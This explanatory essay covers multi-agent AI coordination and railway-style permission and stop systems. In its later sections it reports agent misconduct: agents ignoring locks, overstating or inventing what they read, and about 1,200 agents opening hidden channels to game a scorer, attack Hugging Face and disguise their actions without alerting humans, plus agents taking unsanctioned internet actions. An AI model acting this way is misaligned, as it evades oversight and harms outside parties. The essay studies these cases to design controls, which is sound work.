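No model did better than choosing at random. Dijkstra had worried about identical machines acting in step, and copies of one model with the same instructions tend to reach for the same side at the same time, a pattern that random choices break.

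With only 20 trials, GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. The benchmark also defines deadlock broadly. It counts a trial as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though one of them could still put a fork down. It also counts trials that run out of time. These timeouts explain Claude's poor result when taking turns, where it chose to wait in about 36 per cent of its actions and no circle of waiting formed.

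A simple ordering rule could prevent deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told copies of Gemini that even-numbered philosophers should take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach first for the same fork, and whoever misses it holds nothing, so the philosophers cannot all be holding one fork while waiting for another. Deadlock fell from 90 per cent to zero in 20 trials. Telling the philosophers to wait a turn or two at random also brought it to zero, but they ate only about 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the ordering rule.

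When the agents exchanged one round of messages before each step, the deadlock rate was still 87 per cent. Three rounds brought it down to zero, but even then the agents did what they had announced only 76 per cent of the time. An ordering rule needs no messages, and software can enforce it if the agents don't follow it.

In June 2026 the same researchers tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). Five philosophers took five turns each, in a random order. Over 30 games per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. The two studies used different instructions, tools and turns, so comparing them does not show whether models are improving. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns in the first study, but its successor, GPT-5.4,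 did in more than half its games in the second, so the set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

The June study also shows that agents can score well without liveness. Its scoring gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for unfairness and idleness. Mistral-Small 24B, a small open model, scored 0.83 on average, close to the best score of 0.87, yet its philosophers never ate. Even Claude's philosophers together ate only about 2.6 meals per game.

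### Who keeps track of what an agent has read?

A version check needs a list of what the agent read. Agents could supply the list themselves, but *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on them. Khan asked agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, which shared items they had used at each step. Reviewers then examined a sample of 400 step-item pairs. The "over-claim rate", the share of listed items that the reviewer judged the agent had not used, was 32 per cent when the reviewer was another AI model and 49 per cent when it was a person.

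The over-claim rate measures how far agents overstate what they read, not how often they conflict or how much damage follows. If an agent lists too much, the system rejects some writes that would have been safe. Leaving out something the agent relied on is more dangerous, and the rate does not cover omissions.

S-Bus, a server between the agents and their shared documents, avoids the question by keeping its own record of each item an agent fetches and the item's version number. It rejects an agent's write if any of those items has changed since the agent fetched it. Khan tested this on agents planning data systems. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on something out of date, compared with none of 638 with it on.

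In a separate stress test, S-Bus and two ordinary databases rejected all 427,308 conflicting writes. Ordinary database software can therefore check versions just as safely as S-Bus, provided it receives a record of what each agent has read.

Like a track circuit, the server's record does not depend on anyone's report. But it shows only that an agent fetched an item, not that the item affected its decision. S-Bus also cannot make agents agree. When several agents wrote to one shared document, an AI judge found contradictions in every result with S-Bus on and in 86 per cent with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including contradictory ones. Without it, later writes erased earlier ones, which removed some of the contradictions.

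Frequent rejections can also threaten liveness. Khan calculated that if 32 agents were writing to the same item, each would need up to 28 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways of checking agents' actions. Three small open models proposed 3,456 actions, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and the researchers changed the situation before each action took effect. When the check relied on the agent to state which version of the record it had read, unsafe writes got through in 4.9 per cent of decisions. This happened because models sometimes stated a version they had never seen, and the researchers' change happened to bring the record to that version number. When the check used the version the software had recorded, none did.

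The researchers also tried checking and then writing as separate steps. When another change fell between the two, 45.5 per cent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. Dijkstra's first pair of flags failed for the same reason.

Reliable version checks blocked 80 per cent of actions in cases where the change was harmless, such as a note added to the record. That percentage depends on which harmless changes the researchers included, but the problem is general because the version number changes with every edit, whether or not the edit matters.

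Zheng and colleagues' alternative was to check the conditions that make the action safe. Before publishing a set of data, for instance, the system would check that the data had still passed validation. This blocked no harmless cases and caught every unsafe case involving a condition on its list. But it missed all five of the hazards they tested that were not on the list.

### Letting the agents repair the damage

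Perhaps the agent is better placed to judge whether a change matters. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system built on this idea. In one example, some of a group of online services are running a faulty version of their software. Agent A has to find and repair these, while agent B has to set up a trial copy of one service. B looks up which version the service is running before A repairs it, and A lists the services before B's copy exists. The trial copy therefore gets the faulty software, and both agents report success.

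CoAgent puts the two agents in an order before they start, then lets both work without waiting. If the agent earlier in the order changes something the later one has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one, which decides whether the change affects its work and repairs only what it needs to. In the example, B corrects a single setting and keeps the rest of its work.

The fixed order stops the agents from reacting to each other endlessly. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each were notified of the other's change, each would correct its own number, triggering another notice. With a fixed order, only the later agent corrects its number, and the process ends. Before each action, CoAgent also prepares a way to undo it, so it can reverse and redo changes that arrive in the wrong order.

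Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to online services. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
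| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Locks and optimistic control both made the results much more reliable, but they lost nearly all the time that working in parallel had saved. The deadlocks came from shared locks. Agents read widely at the start, and then each tried to change something the other had read. Under optimistic control, the agents processed 1.83 times as much text as they would have working one at a time, because they had to repeat work. With CoAgent, they processed 1.15 times as much.

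The researchers designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the test measures how well the methods handle conflicts, not how often conflicts happen. The test also involved only two agents at a time, and agents in a larger group might send each other many more notices. The 5 per cent of notices that agents misjudged also matter, because CoAgent's guarantee of a correct result depends on agents judging every notice correctly. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, which is plausible, but they did not test any on these tasks.

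A looser arrangement can also help. In *AgentRoom* (August 2026), Cho and Lee let agents claim files and post progress messages in a workspace that merged their edits automatically. Two agents abandoned fewer tasks than one. Cho and Lee concluded that the coordination mattered more than the automatic merging, though they tried only four main programming tasks.

### What the three approaches depend on

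Yang and colleagues want the system to control access because they doubt that better models alone will prevent conflicts. With enough agents, they argue, conflicts become almost certain however capable each agent is. They add that negotiating in ordinary language is inefficient and that nobody can audit a coordination method that exists only inside a model. Lyu and colleagues object that a system working from outside can only delay an agent or discard its work, and that it will do both far too often because it cannot tell a harmless change from one that matters. A third approach, suggested by Cursor's experience, is to plan the work so that agents seldom need the same resource.

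The disagreement comes partly from differences in the work. Cursor was writing software from scratch, so its planners could choose the boundaries between tasks. Each worker could have its own copy of the code, and errors could be fixed later. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents scored 63.3 per cent when they had separate copies and the system checked their work when merging it. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5 per cent, slightly worse than a single agent's 57.2 per cent.

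In existing projects, people and agents start tasks without a common plan. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier count of 33,596 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects, 79 per cent of which were awaiting a decision at the same time as another agent's proposal. It is also impossible to give every agent its own copy of a live database or a running service. Even where separate copies are possible, dividing the work by file would not have prevented the failure over the renamed function, because A and B were already working in different files, but a test after merging would have caught it.

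Repair suits work in which agents read widely, most overlaps are harmless and mistakes are easy to undo. It also needs a model with good enough judgement for the task. An agent that learned of the new function name could correct one line in seconds, but under optimistic control it would have to start again.

Locks and version checks make more sense when a mistake would be serious and people can say in advance exactly what needs protecting. They cause the least delay when agents need the resource only briefly. An agent could do its reasoning first, then take the lock, check that its information is still current, act and release the lock, all within a second. If the information has changed, the agent has to redo its reasoning, but it hasn't kept other agents waiting while it reasoned.

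The approaches also overlap more than the argument suggests. CoAgent leaves repairs to the agents but lets them act only through tools that declare what they read and change. For actions that cannot be undone, such as making a payment or sending an email outside the company, CoAgent makes the agent wait until every agent before it in the order has finished, instead of relying on repair.

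## How would railway-style permissions for AI agents work?

Agents delay one another least if they take a lock only when they are ready to act. But some of Cursor's agents ignored the locks, so telling agents to work this way is not enough. A permission system could enforce this. It is software outside the agents that grants or refuses their requests to act on shared resources.

Suppose the company with the booking service now has twenty agents that are allowed to change its database, its configuration (settings such as the wording of emails) and its release process (which puts new versions of the program into use). The design below is hypothetical, but programmers have used most of its parts for years.

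### The conflict table

Like a junction, the service needs a table of actions that must not overlap.

| Action | Must not overlap with | What the system checks for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down or delete a database server | Another server change, a table change, a release | Another server is running with an up-to-date copy of the data |
| Change the database's tables | A server change, another table change, a release | A recent backup exists |
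| Change the email settings | Another settings change, a release | The new settings are in a valid format |
| Release a new version | Everything, including another release | The version passed its tests with the present tables and settings |

One agent may change the email settings while another changes the database, because neither change affects the other. A release has to happen alone, because the program uses both the email settings and the database.

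If one agent asks to delete the spare database server while another asks to shut down the live one, the rule against overlapping server changes makes one of them wait. But if the first agent has already deleted the spare when the second asks, the two actions don't overlap. The permission system then has to check whether another server is running and refuse the shutdown because none is. A railway interlocking also checks both for conflicts between requests and for the current state of the equipment.

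### From the request to the release

Suppose agent A wants to add a column to the table of bookings.

1. A plans the change without reserving anything, then sends a request that names the action and the table.
2. The permission system checks that no conflicting permit is in force. It reads the state of the database itself, and it checks that nothing A relied on has changed, using its own record of what A fetched.
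3. If everything is in order, the system issues permit 33. The permit names the agent, the action and the table, and it expires after two minutes. Checking and issuing form one indivisible step, so no other agent can obtain a permit in between.
4. A sends its command and the permit to the database. A program in front of the database refuses the command if it does not match the permit, if the permit has expired, or if its number is lower than the newest the program has seen.
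5. A reports that it has finished. The permission system examines the database, and allows conflicting actions only once it has confirmed that the change is complete.

As with interlocking, agents only make requests, and they must not have passwords that would let them reach the database another way. The system also checks that the command matches the permit. No equipment made the equivalent check at Abermule.

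An agent asks for everything an action needs in a single request, and the system grants all of it or none. This prevents deadlock between permits, because no agent holds one permit while waiting for another. Starvation is still possible, because a release conflicts with everything and could wait forever if other permits kept overlapping.

### Why permits expire

If agent A crashed while holding a permit that never expired, nobody else could change the database until a person stepped in. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with a similar problem in computer networks. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them each time, but the copies could become out of date. A lease gives its holder stated rights for a limited time. Here, the server needed the holder's approval to change a file during the lease. If the holder crashed and did not reply, the server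 made the change once the lease expired.

A shorter lease reduces the delay after a crash but needs more frequent renewal. Gray and Cheriton used measurements of file use on their own system to calculate the effect of different lease lengths. For a file that only one workstation was using, a ten-second lease would cut the messages needed to keep copies current to a tenth of the number needed when checking every time. Total traffic at the server would then be only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expired. The same trade-off applies to an agent's permit, although the permit has to last longer because it must cover the whole change.

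Leases depend on clocks, so the holder has to treat its lease as ending earlier than the server does:

holder's term = server's term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If a two-minute permit takes five seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by a second, the agent should rely on it for only 114 seconds. A fast server clock or a slow agent clock is dangerous because the agent may keep using a permit that has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

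In the 1989 design, the server also had to honour existing leases after a crash. The simplest way was to record the longest term it had granted and, after restarting, allow no changes until that much time had passed. A permission system that lost its permits when it restarted would repeat the failure on the Cambrian lines, where a restart erased the speed limits. The server also granted no new leases on a file while a change to that file was waiting. Similarly, once a release had waited for, say, five minutes, the permission system could stop issuing conflicting permits until the release had gone through.

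An agent's command may still be running when the agent's permit expires. Expiry should therefore end only the agent's right to send commands, and the database should stay reserved until the system confirms that the change is complete or never began. Many databases can group commands into a transaction, which takes effect entirely or not at all, so half-finished changes should be rare there. A software release that has reached three of eight machines is harder to handle, and the system may have to keep everything reserved and call a person.

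### The agent that returns late

Gray and Cheriton's file server granted the leases and also received the changes, so it could compare the two. In the booking service, the permission system grants permits but the database receives the commands. An agent may pause between getting a permit and sending a command, perhaps because the company that runs its model is overloaded.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Newest permit number at the database |
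|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Receives permit 33, then pauses | | 33 |
| 10:02 | Its permit expires, and the system confirms that A has changed nothing | | 33 |
| 10:03 | | Receives permit 34 and reads the table | 34 |
| 10:04 | | Changes the table | 34 |
| 10:05 | Resumes and sends its command with permit 33, which the database refuses | | 34 |

Kleppmann (2016), a computer scientist who studies distributed systems, explains this case with the same two numbers, which he calls fencing tokens. Checking the time just before sending its command isn't enough for A, because A could pause after the check or the network could delay the command. He mentions an incident at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

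An earlier paper, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006), describes Google's system for issuing locks. A program that acquired a lock also received a count of how many times the lock had been acquired, and sent this number with each write. The file server needed only one extra instruction, to reject any write with a number lower than the current one. Programmers can now get a ready-made lock with fencing numbers in Hazelcast, which stores data across several machines. The notes for etcd, a similar data store, include two small programs that demonstrate the failure and the fix.

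Even if the database refuses any permit older than the newest it has received, it can still accept a command under an expired permit. Suppose the database first received permit 34 with B's command at 10:04. If A resumed at 10:03:30 and the database's clock was slow enough for permit 33 to appear valid, the database would accept A's command. B had already read the table by then, so B's change would be based on outdated data. Kleppmann recommends using the number for every access under the lock, which would include B's reading of the table. It would be safer still if the permission system sent 34 to the database first and gave B the permit only after the database had acknowledged the number.

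The gap is wider when an action on one resource conflicts with an action on another. If permit 34 were for a release, B would present it to the release process, and the database might never receive it. The permission system therefore has to send each new number to every resource where a conflicting action could happen. The number for a release goes to the database, the configuration and the release process. The number for a change to the email settings goes to the configuration and the release process but not to the database, because another agent may hold a valid permit there with a lower number.

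The numbers must also never decrease. Kleppmann points out that a counter on one machine is lost if the machine fails, and counters on several machines can get out of sync. Chubby usually runs on five machines and records a change only once a majority of them have it, so it can survive the loss of two. A permission system on a single computer would be easier to build, but a fault could stop all work or cause it to reissue an old number.

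Chubby's locks were advisory, so a program could change a file without holding its lock, which would be the wrong design for agents. Burrows gives several reasons for the choice. Many locks protected resources that belonged to other services, and Google would have had to modify those services to make the locks compulsory. Administrators sometimes needed to reach locked files. Programmers also wrote checks into their own code, so compulsory locks would have added little. That last reason does not hold for agents that forget to take the lock. Administrators would still sometimes need access, so the company would need a safe way to override the system.

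Some older services cannot check permit numbers. For these, Chubby can wait up to a minute before giving a failed program's lock to another program. Burrows calls this imperfect because it protects the resource only if any late commands arrive within that time.

### What an agent must know before it acts

The agents could instead tell one another what they intend to do, without a central permission system. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, studied a similar arrangement for cars that agree by radio which of them may cross a road junction. They proved their results mathematically for junctions of any shape and any number of cars.

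A conflict table lists which moves through the junction are compatible. A policy then sets which moves cars may make at each moment, as a cycle of traffic lights would. Each car goes if it knows that it is at the front of its lane and that the policy permits its move, and otherwise waits. Here, a car "knows" something if it is true in every situation consistent with the car's information. If a car receives no signal from the lane on its left, but that lane might hold a car with a broken transmitter, the first car does not know that the lane is empty.

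Alpturer and colleagues prove that cars following this rule will not collide if the policy never permits two conflicting moves at once. They also prove a converse, that any collision-free method in which only cars at the front may go amounts to this rule with some conflict-free policy. The policy can be fitted to the method after the fact, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. But it does mean that every safe method must give a car enough information to be certain of its permission before it enters.

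Cars with too little information lose time but stay safe. If they share a clock but send no messages, they can take fixed turns, though a car will sometimes wait at an empty junction. If every car broadcasts everything it has seen and heard, and no radio fails, the cars can avoid all unnecessary waiting. Broadcasting much less can be enough, such as only each front car's lane and intended exit.

In this model, a car enters the junction as soon as it decides to go, whereas an agent's command may arrive minutes after the agent sends it. The agent can never rule out, from what it observes, that its permit will have expired by then, so by this definition it never knows that the permit will still be valid. The last check therefore has to happen at the database. The agent needs to know very little, and it does not have to follow what the other nineteen are doing, because the permission system keeps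 track of that.

### Checking tool calls against rules

An agent acts by sending a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and some values, such as "delete server" and "server 2". An ordinary program can check the call against a rule without interpreting the agent's reasons.

The oldest rules of this kind are access control lists, which Chubby also uses. Each file has a list of the users who may write to it, but their permission doesn't depend on what else is happening in the system. Both agents in the booking example could have been on the list for the database servers, and the service would still have failed.

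S-Bus and the checker that Zheng and colleagues built also take the current state into account. The booking service's permission system would combine similar checks with a table of actions that must not overlap.

OpenAI also uses a check based on judgement for its own staff. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes Auto-Review, a feature that employees must normally turn on when they use the company's coding agent. It refers actions that look dangerous back to the user. This kind of check can catch a dangerous action that nobody wrote a rule for, but it will sometimes be wrong.

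Those errors matter more when an agent keeps trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that models trained for long tasks are persistent, which gives them more chances to do something unwanted. The company paused internal access to one such model after finding new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. If a reviewer catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions, an agent that tries 100 different dangerous actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent.

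A fixed rule blocks the same call every time, but it lets through any dangerous call it doesn't cover. The two kinds of check therefore work best together, with rules for the actions in the conflict table and judgement for everything else. The system should also count how many times it refuses each agent, and after twenty refusals it should stop that agent until a person has looked at what the agent is trying to do.

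### What the permissions cost

Suppose each task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent writes only during the last minute. With no permissions, each agent finishes six tasks an hour, so twenty agents finish 120. If a single lock covers the whole task, only one agent can work at a time, and the total falls to six.

If the lock covers only the writing, the agents can finish at most 60 tasks an hour, because each task needs the lock for a minute. Ten agents would be enough to reach that limit. With twenty, each agent spends ten minutes waiting for every ten it works, and the other nineteen all write something between its reading and its writing. If each of those changes has a one in twenty chance of affecting what the agent read, 62 per cent of writes will be based on out-of-date information. The permission system would detect these before issuing a permit, but the agents would have to plan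 again.

A conflict table lets agents make some changes at the same time. Suppose that of every twenty tasks, ten change the email settings, eight change the database and two are releases. The settings changes take ten minutes, and the database changes can run alongside them. The releases must run alone, which takes another two minutes. The system can handle all twenty tasks in twelve minutes, or 100 tasks an hour.

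Reading the state beforehand and confirming the change afterwards also take time. If together they add half a minute to each permit, the twenty tasks take 18 minutes.

| Arrangement | Most tasks per hour |
|---|---|
| No permissions | 120 |
| One lock for the whole task | 6 |
| One lock for writing only | 60 |
| Conflict table, with instant checks | 100 |
| Conflict table, with half a minute of checks | 67 |
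| The same, but with instant checks for email settings | 80 |

All these figures are upper limits. They assume that permits follow one another without a gap and that no agent has to plan again.

The last row applies Kleppmann's distinction between locks for efficiency and locks for correctness. He suggests asking what would happen if the lock failed. If two agents both reworded an email, somebody could correct it later, so a quick check might be enough. But the company could lose bookings if two agents changed the database's tables at once.

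Faster writing would raise the limit, but adding agents would not. Suppose each agent prepares its change in advance, so that writing takes ten seconds instead of a minute. With half a minute of checks, each permit would last 40 seconds, and the system could handle 150 tasks an hour. Twenty agents would finish fewer than that if each still had to think for nine minutes per task.

### What an agent can do in 35 seconds

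Permits control what agents may start, but people also need to be able to stop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that halting a research job's model output takes 35 seconds.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for withdrawing a job's permission to use a model. It connects all the company's research jobs that use a model, including those that train and test agents. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring software examines a model's reasoning and actions, and when it finds something serious, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not.

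The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. It may act on a permission for up to 35 seconds after somebody withdraws it, which is called a stale read. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

Two features of the design resemble good railway practice. First, the stop does not depend on the programs that researchers write, so it still works on a job if somebody forgot to include a stop function. Second, if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more model output, just as a track circuit with a broken wire shows the track as occupied.

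The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster stop mechanism would have saved little of that time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

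Even 35 seconds is long for software. An agent that sends a command every two seconds could send about 17 more before it stopped, and twenty such agents could send 350. The number of commands may matter less than what each one does, since a single command can delete a whole table. Some work also continues after the model has stopped, just as the train at Talerddig kept moving after its brakes came on as ordered. If an agent has started a program that deletes a thousand old bookings a second, the program will delete 35,000 while the stop takes effect and then continue, because it needs no more output from the model.

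The permission system could stop every agent from acting faster by blocking commands at the resources themselves. It would stop issuing permits and send a new minimum permit number to the database, the configuration and the release process. Every existing permit would then be too old, so each resource would refuse the next command it received, even if the model was still producing output. This would take only as long as sending a message, but it would not stop a command the database had already accepted unless the database could cancel it.

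Some actions therefore need limits before they start, because any later stop could come too late.

| Action | Why stopping the model may not help | Limit to set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying money or emailing customers | Nobody can reliably take it back | A maximum amount or number for each permit |
| Deleting records | One command can delete all of them | Small batches, with a backup the agent cannot reach |
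| Starting a background program | It runs without the model | A time after which the machine ends it |
| Creating passwords or editing the conflict table | Other agents can use the new access later | Approval by a person |

A stop can also leave a change half made. To limit the damage, a permit for a release could work like a movement authority and cover only one machine at a time. If a stop order came while the agent was changing the third machine, the agent would finish or undo that change and get no permit for the fourth. The company would need to test beforehand that the old and new versions could run side by side.

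Smaller permits make stopping safer but slow the work down. Suppose an agent has to delete 100,000 old records. If each permit covers 500, the agent can delete at most 500 more records after a stop order, but it needs 200 permits. At half a minute of checks per permit, the checks alone take 100 minutes. Permits for 5,000 records would cut that to ten minutes but let the agent delete up to 5,000 records after a stop order.

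## What would such permissions fail to prevent?

Even if the booking service's permission system works perfectly, it prevents only the kinds of clash listed in the conflict table. A similar guarantee on a railway rules out most collisions, but agents can do harm without causing any of the listed clashes.

### Conflicts nobody has listed

Railway engineers can find most conflicts by reading the track plan, but office work has no equivalent. Suppose one agent changes the booking service's emails to promise refunds within seven days, while another changes the payment system so that refunds go out once a month. The agents work in different systems, and each change is valid on its own. Making the agents take turns would not help unless the second had a reason to read what the first had written.

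The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as kinds of action are added. The four kinds in the booking service's table make ten pairs, counting each kind paired with itself, but 200 kinds would make 20,100. Checking pairs is enough to prevent two trains from colliding, but it can miss conflicts that involve three or more actions. If a company has three backups, any two agents might safely delete one each, but a third deletion would leave none.

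A company might ask an AI model to fill in such a large table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on using language models to look for hazards, argues that the tool doing the analysis can fail and needs the same scrutiny. The hazards it lists include a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

The company could make the table stricter by allowing only the combinations somebody has approved. Any other action would have to run alone or wait for a person. An unfamiliar action would then cause delay instead of damage, but the table could still contain a wrong approval.

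Another safeguard is to monitor results as well as actions. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience of safety-critical systems to recommend "guards", simple separate checks that keep a system within safe limits. Operators can monitor a nuclear reactor through a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything inside it. A guard on the booking service might block all changes if the number of bookings fell by 1 per cent in an hour. It could detect damage from an unforeseen conflict, but only once the damage had begun and was affecting something the guard measured. The contradictory refund promise would probably go unnoticed until customers complained.

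### Agents that plan together

Train drivers misread signals and pick up the wrong tablet, but they seldom plan together to defeat the signalling, because they would be on board if the trains collided.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

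A flaw in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or avoided particular steps, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

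The railway's assumption that drivers fail separately does not hold for agents that can share what they find. One driver who passes a red signal does not help the next to do it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in the controls. There is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will find it. If the agents work separately, only one or two are likely to use the gap, but if they share it, all 1,200 can.

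Railways also assume that each driver wants to complete the journey. Some of the July agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its own run after others urged it to. The threat of losing its permits might not deter such an agent.

The agents invented their own permission system, in which shared files had "owners" and agents sent messages such as HOLD and VETO. When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead. But when the rules did work, they helped the agents cooperate on cheating, because mutual exclusion makes shared work more orderly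 whatever its purpose.

The incident does not show how often agents would behave this way in an office. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one unusually persistent research model, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models' abilities. METR's staff had to rely on AI models to read most of the records, and they warned that these models made mistakes. The basic facts are more certain than the percentages because the investigators had the messages themselves.

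The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes something similar from the same month. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took unsanctioned action on the internet. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. An Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so such behaviour is not confined to OpenAI's models. But AISI had also switched off safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access.

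A well-built permission system defends well against joint plans because it does not rely on the agents being honest or independent. Even 1,200 agents working together could not obtain two conflicting permits. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

However, agents working together could split a forbidden plan into permitted parts, or look for a way around the permission system. They might also tamper with the evidence of what they did. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined showed agents disguising their actions, although the cases it found were all small tests. Train drivers cannot normally hide their train from a track circuit. To protect its evidence about agents in a similar way, the company would have to keep its records where the agents could not alter them.

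Keeping agents from communicating at all would be harder. If one agent can change something that another can read, the first can leave a message there. A company can remove unnecessary channels, but agents that share a database will always have at least one.

### Copies and successors

A railway operator knows how many trains it has, but an agent may be able to start more agents. This weakens any limit that applies to each agent separately. If the permission system stops each agent after twenty refusals, 50 copies can still make 1,000 attempts together. If a reviewer catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, at least one of those attempts would almost certainly succeed.

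The company could count refusals for the whole task, not for each agent, and require a permit to start a new agent. That would work only if agents could not start copies of themselves on computers outside the company's control.

Stopping an agent may not stop its plan, either. The agent that set up the main message board in July gave its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The newer agent then organised hundreds of others. People therefore need a way to stop every agent involved in a piece of work at once. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR could not establish why they stopped.

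### When stopping does harm

When in doubt, railways can usually stop trains, because a stationary train is normally safe if the signals protect it. This failed at Talerddig because the train could not stop. An AI agent may leave people worse off even if it stops instantly.

Suppose an agent has to move 500 guests out of a hotel that is closing. It cancels all their rooms, then starts booking new ones. If somebody stops it after 200 new bookings, 300 guests have nowhere to stay. The agent should instead move one guest at a time, booking the new room before cancelling the old one. A stop would then leave at most one guest with two rooms, which costs money but does much less harm. A company can design many tasks this way by asking what would happen if the agent stopped after each step.

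Engineers of critical systems try to prevent errors, but they also plan how to correct an error before it causes harm, how to minimize the loss if the system fails, and how to recover afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical AI systems need all of these.

Some work has no good stopping point. If an agent is defending the company's computers against an intruder, stopping it may let the intruder in. So the company needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over, and has to practise the handover.

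### Permitted actions that add up

Such permissions can fail to prevent harm that accumulates over many agent actions. Block sections don't have this problem, because a section is as safe for the hundredth train of the day as for the first, provided the earlier trains have left.

Suppose each agent may refund up to £50 without approval. If twenty agents each make 100 refunds a day, they can pay out £100,000 a day, although every permit is valid and no two actions conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks "may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale". This happened on a small scale at OpenAI on 4 July, a few days before the attack, when agents used the shared internal service so heavily that it went down.

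A limit on the total can prevent harm that adds up from individually permitted actions. The permission system might allow £5,000 of refunds a day across all agents, then require a person's approval for any more. Such limits work for money, emails or requests, which a program can count. But counting changes to the refund policy won't show whether twenty small ones, each sensible, together make it unfair. To notice that, someone has to read the whole policy from time to time.

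### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and not of any single component. Components can all work as designed and still cause an accident through the way they interact. This happened at Abermule, where the tablet instruments worked properly but the arrangements around them let a train leave with the wrong tablet.

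Leveson treats accident prevention as a problem of control. Whoever is responsible for keeping a system within safe limits needs accurate information, a sound understanding of how the system behaves, and the means to act. An analyst using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses people want to avoid, then checks each instruction a controller can give for four ways it could be unsafe. In the booking service, the controller is the permission system and the instruction is a permit.

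| How a permit could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system does not issue it | The live database server fails, but a release is in progress, so an agent cannot get a permit to start the spare |
| The system issues it when it should not | An agent shuts down a server that another service still needs |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An agent releases a new version before another agent has made the database change it needs |
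| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A permit expires when an agent has moved only half the data |

The first row is easy to miss because refusal counts as the safe answer in a conflict table. STPA requires engineers to ask when refusal would do harm, but they still have to think of the circumstances themselves. The method also takes skilled work, and the analysts must decide how much of the organisation to include.

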